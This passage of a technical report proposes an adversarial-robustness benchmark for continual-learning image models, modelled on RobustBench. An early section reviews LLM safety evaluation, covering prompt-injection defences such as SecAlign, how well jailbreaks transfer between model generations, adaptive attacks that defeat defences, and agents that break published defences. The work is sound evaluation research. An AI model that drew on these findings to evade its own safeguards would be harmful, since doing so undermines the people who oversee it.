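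A defence can make a model less useful without making it refuse requests. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B trained with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, completed far fewer instructions once a conversation had included untrusted text. It sometimes kept answering an earlier question instead of the new one. A single-turn test would miss this, so the column for harmless requests should include longer conversations.

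### Old attacks and changing models

Jailbreaks found on one Gemma generation produced harmful answers on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Kim and Lee found a much higher success rate, 70% or more, when they tested attacks made on old image-model checkpoints against the final one. But each Gemma generation is a new model, while Kim and Lee's checkpoints mostly shared a training history, so the Gemma results don't show how well a jailbreak survives one round of fine-tuning.

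If an evaluator uses only a fixed list of old prompts, a newer model may look safer just because its developers trained against them. Searching for new attacks after each update avoids this, but then a change in the score may come from a better search. Running both tests, with the same search budget for every version of the model, separates the two effects. Defences for language models also need to be tested with attacks tailored to them. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 70% for such attacks against two published defences, including SecAlign.

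With closed models, an outside evaluator can't save checkpoints, and the provider may change the model behind the same name. Newer versions aren't always safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios and found that five became safer and four less safe. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), robustness improved a lot from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but the next minor release lost most of the gain.

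An evaluator can at least record the model's exact version name and the date of every test, and run a small fixed set of prompts at the start and end of each session. A clear shift between the two runs suggests that the model changed during the session. Outsiders usually don't know what training happened between releases, so these tests still only compare one release with another.

### What current benchmarks include and omit

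The continual learning benchmarks for language models described earlier, such as *Continual Learning Exam*, measure whether experience improves an agent's work. The safety studies each cover a different part of the matrix:

| Study | What changes | Skills | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Attacker's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Wu and Yiu | LoRA module | Yes | Yes | No | No |
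| Bach and colleagues | LoRA module | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* | LoRA module | Yes, also under attack | No | No | No |
| Fallah and colleagues | LoRA module | No | No | No | Yes, from the user |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, as task success | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Memory | Yes | No | Yes, as task success | Yes, through a tool |

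*MemEvoBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents whose memory has become unsafe, including a comparison with the memory removed. It does not test repeated updates to the model's weights.

None of the four LoRA studies tests whether, after each update, a model still ignores instructions hidden in documents. Such a test would be especially useful for a company that regularly fine-tunes an assistant on new data and lets it read customers' emails.

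## What a standard adversarial benchmark would specify

RobustBench, the shared benchmark for image classifiers trained once, is a good starting point for a continual learning benchmark. Some of its rules apply directly, but others do not work when the model keeps changing.

### How RobustBench works

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain the flaws in earlier shared tests in *RobustBench*. The RobustML website collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to attack those defences, but too few did. DEEPSEC averaged accuracy over several attacks, although an attacker would use the most effective one. Two competitions had deadlines, so they couldn't include later defences.

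The organizers of RobustBench run the same strong attack on every model themselves. The main rules are:

- The attacker knows the whole model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate track limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5.
- The standard attack is the full AutoAttack, which leaves submitters no settings to choose.
- A model must have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and predict without running an optimization loop.
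- Submitters provide a public paper and the trained model. The organizers mark an entry without a model as "unverified" and may remove it later.
- Anyone can submit a stronger attack. The leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy found next to the AutoAttack result.

The third rule excludes defences that, in most cases, only make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust.

AutoAttack also warns the evaluator if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this warning because of one model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%.

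AutoAttack is partly random, but this hardly affects the scores. When the organizers ran it with four seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points for every model.

### The leaderboard today

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the reference benchmark. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 defended models in RobustBench's four main tracks, none from after 2024. As of August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the benchmark's code as March 31, 2025. The leaderboard may therefore miss recent progress.

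The top of the CIFAR-10 ranking shows why the extra attacks matter. Bunzel lists the model MeanSparse as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues give the same model 73.10% and rank it second, behind a model with 73.71%. The documentation seems to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so a stronger attack probably lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about two percentage points and moved it out of first place.

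Bunzel's main criticism is that the leaderboard doesn't show how much each defence reduces clean accuracy. Measuring this requires the accuracy of an undefended model with exactly the same architecture, which Bunzel found published in only 90 of the 186 cases. In those cases, the average drop ranged from 4 points in one track to 14 in another.

### Where the rules fail for continual learners

The organizer-run testing, fixed limits and column for stronger attacks in RobustBench would work just as well for continual learners, but four of its other features would not.

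A RobustBench entry is a single model, which for a continual learner would normally be the final checkpoint. Readers can't tell from that checkpoint's score whether the model lost its robustness on old tasks or never had it.

RobustBench also puts no limit on memory or training data, though it flags models that used extra data. In continual learning, a submitter with unlimited memory could store every image and retrain on all of them.

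The rule that a model must always give the same answer to the same input also needs a provision for systems that keep learning during the test. In the standard protocol described in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), for example, the model adapts to each batch of test images, so its answer to one image can depend on the images before it. The main tracks should require frozen checkpoints, and systems that adapt during testing need a separate track.

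Finally, the rule about gradients could exclude methods that select from stored prompts, because the selection has no useful gradient. These methods are too common to leave out, so the organizers should accept them provided someone also runs an attack designed for the selection step.

### Separate tracks for separate attackers

The benchmark should have at least four tracks:

| Track | What the attacker has | What the attacker changes | Main result |
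|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | The current checkpoint | Test images, by up to 8/255 | Robust matrix |
| Old version | One earlier checkpoint | Test images, by up to 8/255 | Success rate for each task and pair of checkpoints |
| New data | The training data for one task | A stated share of that data | Damage to earlier, poisoned and later tasks |
| Stored memory | Write access to the replay buffer | A stated share of the stored examples | Damage to each task |

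The tracks shouldn't share an overall score, because a defence against altered test images may do nothing against a poisoned buffer. Class-incremental and task-incremental results also belong in separate tables.

The first two tracks need only trained checkpoints. For the other two, the organizers must retrain every method on poisoned data, which requires working training code and much more computation, so it would make sense to launch the first two and add the others later.

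### Data and task order

Split-CIFAR100 with ten tasks is the best first dataset. Five of the seven studies compared earlier use it, it takes little computation, and its ten-class tasks work with standard AutoAttack.

The organizers should publish the exact training, validation and test images. They could run the attacks on a fixed sample of 20 test images per class, or 200 per task. RobustBench also uses a fixed sample, 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 images, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on a sample of 1,024 images.

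There are about $10^{92}$ ways to divide 100 classes into ten ordered tasks, so a benchmark can test only a tiny fraction of them. The organizers could publish three orders made with the method of Lai and colleagues. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, the easy order puts them in neighbouring tasks, and the third order is random. A paper should report each order separately, because the mean of two extremes and one random order doesn't estimate the mean over all orders. Lai and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so nobody knows yet whether their hard order is also hard for robustness.

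Submitters should choose all their settings on a different dataset with the same number of tasks and classes, as Cha and Cho propose. This includes the settings for adversarial training. For example, they could use 100 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, with the images reduced to CIFAR's size.

### Memory, pretraining and computation

*LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes papers for counting memory inconsistently, since some methods store images and others features. It proposes a single memory budget for everything a method stores.

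Memory use can differ greatly between methods. A CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so a buffer of 2,000 images takes about 6 MB. A ResNet-18 network has about 11 million weights and takes about 45 MB, enough space for more than 14,000 images. If a method adds a new ResNet-18 for each task, the four extra networks it has by task 5 take more space than the entire CIFAR-100 training set. A table that lists only "images in buffer" would make this method appear to use little memory.

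Each entry should list the size in bytes of everything the method keeps between tasks, including images, features, old weights and extra networks. It should also list peak training memory, GPU hours and the number of forward and backward passes.

The benchmark should list results from pretrained models in a separate table. Otherwise a submitter could start with a robust CIFAR-100 model from RobustBench that has already been trained on all 100 classes.

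### Every checkpoint

With three orders and three seeds per order, a method has nine runs and 90 checkpoints, which take up about 4 GB for ResNet-18. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since RobustBench's model collection took up about 24 GB when Croce and colleagues described it, and fitted into a storage plan that cost two dollars a month.

Each checkpoint must include everything the model uses to make predictions, such as class averages or stored prompts. Submitters should also provide a software environment in which the checkpoints run, because published code alone is often not enough. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers on defences with public code and could reproduce only 46 of them after a few hours of work on each, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

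### A fixed attack and an adaptive one

The organizers should run the full AutoAttack at 8/255 for every cell of the robust matrix. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of the four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies came out about half a point higher than those on RobustBench's leaderboard. That difference is harmless within one paper, but it could change rankings across papers, since the fourth and fifth models in the CIFAR-10 documentation are less than 0.4 points apart.

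A single perturbation limit isn't enough to compare weak models. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces nearly all undefended models to less than 10% accuracy, which leaves little difference between their scores. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. A continual learning benchmark could do the same for the final checkpoint. An evaluator can start with the smallest limit and, at each larger one, attack only the images the model still classifies correctly, because an image that fails at 1/255 also fails at every larger limit.

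The organizers should apply the 0.2-percentage-point threshold for the Square Attack warning to all of a checkpoint's images pooled together, rather than to each task. With 200 images per task, a single image is worth half a point and would exceed the threshold by itself. At the final checkpoint, the pool has 2,000 images, so 0.2 points is four images.

Every entry also needs an attack designed for its method. Submitters should provide one, but they have little reason to make it strong, so outsiders should be able to submit others. The score should count an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

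Language models may make attacking each entry much easier. The best agent in the tests by Carlini and colleagues broke 21% of the real defences in March 2025, and AI agents have become far better at programming since. The organizers could give an agent the same fixed budget for each entry. A failed attack would be weak evidence of robustness, but a successful one is easy to verify.

### A fixed test set for old attacks

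For attacks from old checkpoints, the images must stay the same as the checkpoints change, unlike in the test by Kim and Lee.

The evaluator should attack the 200 fixed images for each task on every checkpoint that has learned the task, and save the altered images. The attack should be PGD, run for its full number of steps, rather than AutoAttack. The saved images should then be tested on every later checkpoint. With ten tasks, there are 165 combinations of task, old checkpoint and later checkpoint, so this testing takes only 33,000 forward passes per run.

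The organizers could also publish altered images made on their own models, so that every entry is tested on the same ones. They should use both defended and undefended models to make these images, because Croce and colleagues found that attacks made on robust networks transfer poorly to non-robust ones.

### Reference points and published results

Each results table needs two reference models with the same network and defence as the entries. One trains on the tasks in sequence with adversarial training and no protection against forgetting. The other trains on all the data together. If their robust accuracies are $A_{\text{seq}}$ and $A_{\text{joint}}$, a method with robust accuracy $A$ closes this share of the gap:

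$$G=\frac{A-A_{\text{seq}}}{A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{seq}}}$$

On Split-CIFAR10, Mi and colleagues reported 15.65% for sequential training, 50.93% for joint training, and 27.28% for replay with 5,120 images. Replay therefore closed 33% of the gap between sequential and joint training.

Submitters should also train an undefended version of their method, so that readers don't have to search, as Bunzel did, to find out how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. Cho and colleagues have already defined 16 baselines for comparison with other defences. Six are forms of adversarial training or distillation, and ten are continual learning methods adapted to train on attacked images.

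For each run, the organizers should publish the complete clean and robust matrices and a file showing which images the model classified correctly before and after the attack. From that file, anyone can calculate a new metric, examine a single class or compare two methods image by image.

### Re-testing and versions

Scores become outdated as attacks improve. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later research showed to be ineffective. *Auto-ART* describes a newer attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

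Software can change the results too. Croce and colleagues found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed a model's clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points. In 2022, they corrected an error in how RobustBench resized some corrupted images, and the top two models in that ranking swapped places.

The benchmark therefore needs a version number that covers the images, attacks and software together. Once a year, say, the organizers should decide whether to adopt a stronger standard attack. If they do, they should run it on all the stored checkpoints and publish the results under a new version number, keeping the old results available. A paper should state the version it used and never compare scores from different versions. When someone breaks a single defence between versions, the organizers can update that entry immediately and date the change.

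Maintaining a benchmark takes years of work, and RobustBench's lack of recent entries suggests that this is hard to sustain. The benchmark should have named maintainers and a plan for replacing them.

### How many images to attack

With 200 images per task, the 55 cells of a ten-task matrix require 11,000 attacked images. Using three task orders, with three seeds for each, raises the total to 99,000, or to 495,000 if all 1,000 test images per task are attacked.

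The price of a smaller sample is more uncertainty. If a model has robust accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% sampling error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 20% robust accuracy, this is 5.5 points for one task with 200 images and 1.8 points for the average over ten tasks. A compromise is to use the full test sets only for the final checkpoint, which supplies the main score:

| Images attacked | Total for nine runs | Final error, one task | Final error, ten-task average |
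|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per task | 99,000 | 5.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 200 per task, all 1,000 at the final checkpoint | 171,000 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| All 1,000 per task | 495,000 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |

The compromise gives final scores as precise as the full test's, with about a third of the images. Scores for earlier checkpoints would still have the larger error, so small differences in forgetting on a single task would remain unreliable.

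Averaging over nine runs only partly reduces the sampling error, because all the runs use the same images, and an image that is easy to attack in one run will often be easy to attack in the others.

Testing methods on the same images makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose two methods have robust accuracies of 20% and 22% on the same 2,000 images and disagree on 10% of them. The 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.4 points. If each method had its own random sample of 2,000 images, the margin would be 2.5 points, and the two-point lead could easily be chance. These margins don't include variation between seeds or orders, which has to be estimated from the nine runs.

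The computation is manageable. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-100 model with 28.8% robust accuracy in 6.6 hours on one V100 GPU, presumably using all 10,000 test images. At that rate, 99,000 images would take 65 hours and 495,000 would take 327 hours. ResNet-18 is smaller than their network, and the V100 is an old GPU, so the real times should be shorter.

### What existing software supplies

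Avalanche provides most of the continual learning components a benchmark needs. Kluss and Bunzel describe its five modules, which handle datasets and task splits, training methods, metrics, models and logging. Avalanche has no attack module, but they combined it with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which provides PGD and many other attacks.

PyCIL covers only class-incremental learning, but it has many of the methods that a benchmark would include. Cha and Cho used it to compare class-incremental methods. Li, Liu and colleagues find that existing libraries are sometimes hard to extend and are poorly suited to models that combine images and text. Their own library has 19 methods and supports such models.

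The code by Liu and colleagues, which builds on PyCIL, comes closest to a complete test because it also saves the checkpoints and attacks them. But its seven attacks don't suit the main tracks, since they are all targeted and include neither AutoAttack nor ordinary PGD. A standard benchmark could reuse the training and storage code and include the seven attacks as an optional extra track.

A fairly small program still has to be written to load each checkpoint, select the right outputs, run AutoAttack on the fixed images and save both matrices. Agreeing on the rules and maintaining the results will probably take more effort than writing the code.

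### Objections to a standard

A single standard would encourage researchers to tune their methods to it. A method could end up resisting AutoAttack in particular, or working only with the three published class orders. Croce and colleagues share this concern, which is one reason they accept other attacks. Tuning on a separate dataset helps, and the organizers could also keep a fourth class order secret and train the leading methods on it themselves. Some tuning would still happen, but researchers now choose their own datasets, limits and attacks, which gives them more freedom to favour their own method than a public standard would.

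Small pixel changes are also a poor model of real attackers, who can rotate an image, put a sticker on an object or use a different photo. *Auto-ART* supports this objection with tests on leading models, whose average robustness over several types of change was 23.5 points higher than their worst-case robustness. Croce and colleagues themselves describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one. A model that fails when pixel values change by 8/255 will also fail against an attacker who can do that and more, while a model that passes may still be easy to fool in other ways. Later versions of the benchmark should add other types of change as separate tracks.

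The objection to small image datasets is harder to answer. Results can differ greatly between datasets even when the defences are similar. In Bunzel's comparison with undefended models of the same or a related architecture, defended models lost 17.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 8.5 on ImageNet, though the ImageNet attacks had half the perturbation limit. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* warns against treating results from a fixed academic protocol as a measure of general ability. This benchmark should carry the same warning. Split-CIFAR100 can show whether one method keeps its robustness better than another under controlled conditions, and it needs little enough compute for many groups to use. Because it can't show whether a particular product is safe, a company needs its own test, with its own data and update schedule, though it can follow the same procedure.

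The benchmark would rank methods separately in each track, because threat models differ too much for a single overall ranking. All entries in a track face the same attacker, so their results can be compared. A hospital that trains on its own scans may care most about attacks that use old checkpoints, while a company that buys data from many suppliers may care most about poisoning. Each can compare methods using the track for that attack.

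### A checklist for judging a paper today

Until a shared benchmark exists, readers have to check each paper separately:

| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| An attacker who alters test inputs, training data or memory | "Robust" may only mean stable on clean data |
| The setting, number of tasks, class order and everything stored between tasks | Don't compare the scores with another paper's |
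| The limit, norm, number of steps, step size and attacked outputs | Nobody can repeat the attack or judge its strength |
| Clean and robust matrices, or at least the last row and the diagonal | Low forgetting may mean that the model was never robust |
| An undefended model that falls to nearly zero at 8/255 | The attack may be weak |
| Accuracy that keeps falling to zero as the limit grows | Something may be blocking the attack |
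| AutoAttack and a black-box attack, compared with PGD on each task | Misleading gradients may have gone unnoticed |
| An attack designed for the method, aimed at the classifier that makes the predictions | Treat the robust accuracy as a loose upper limit |
| Attacks from earlier checkpoints, if outsiders could obtain them | The results cover only attacks on the current version |
| Sequential and joint adversarial training with the same network | The reader can't tell how much of the possible gain the method achieves |
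| For poisoning, a matched clean run, a random-noise control and the poisoned share of the task | The damage may come from noise or chance |
| Several seeds and orders, and a lead larger than the error | The ranking may be chance |
| Settings chosen without the test data or later tasks | The scores are probably too high |
| Public code and all checkpoints | Nobody else can try a stronger attack |
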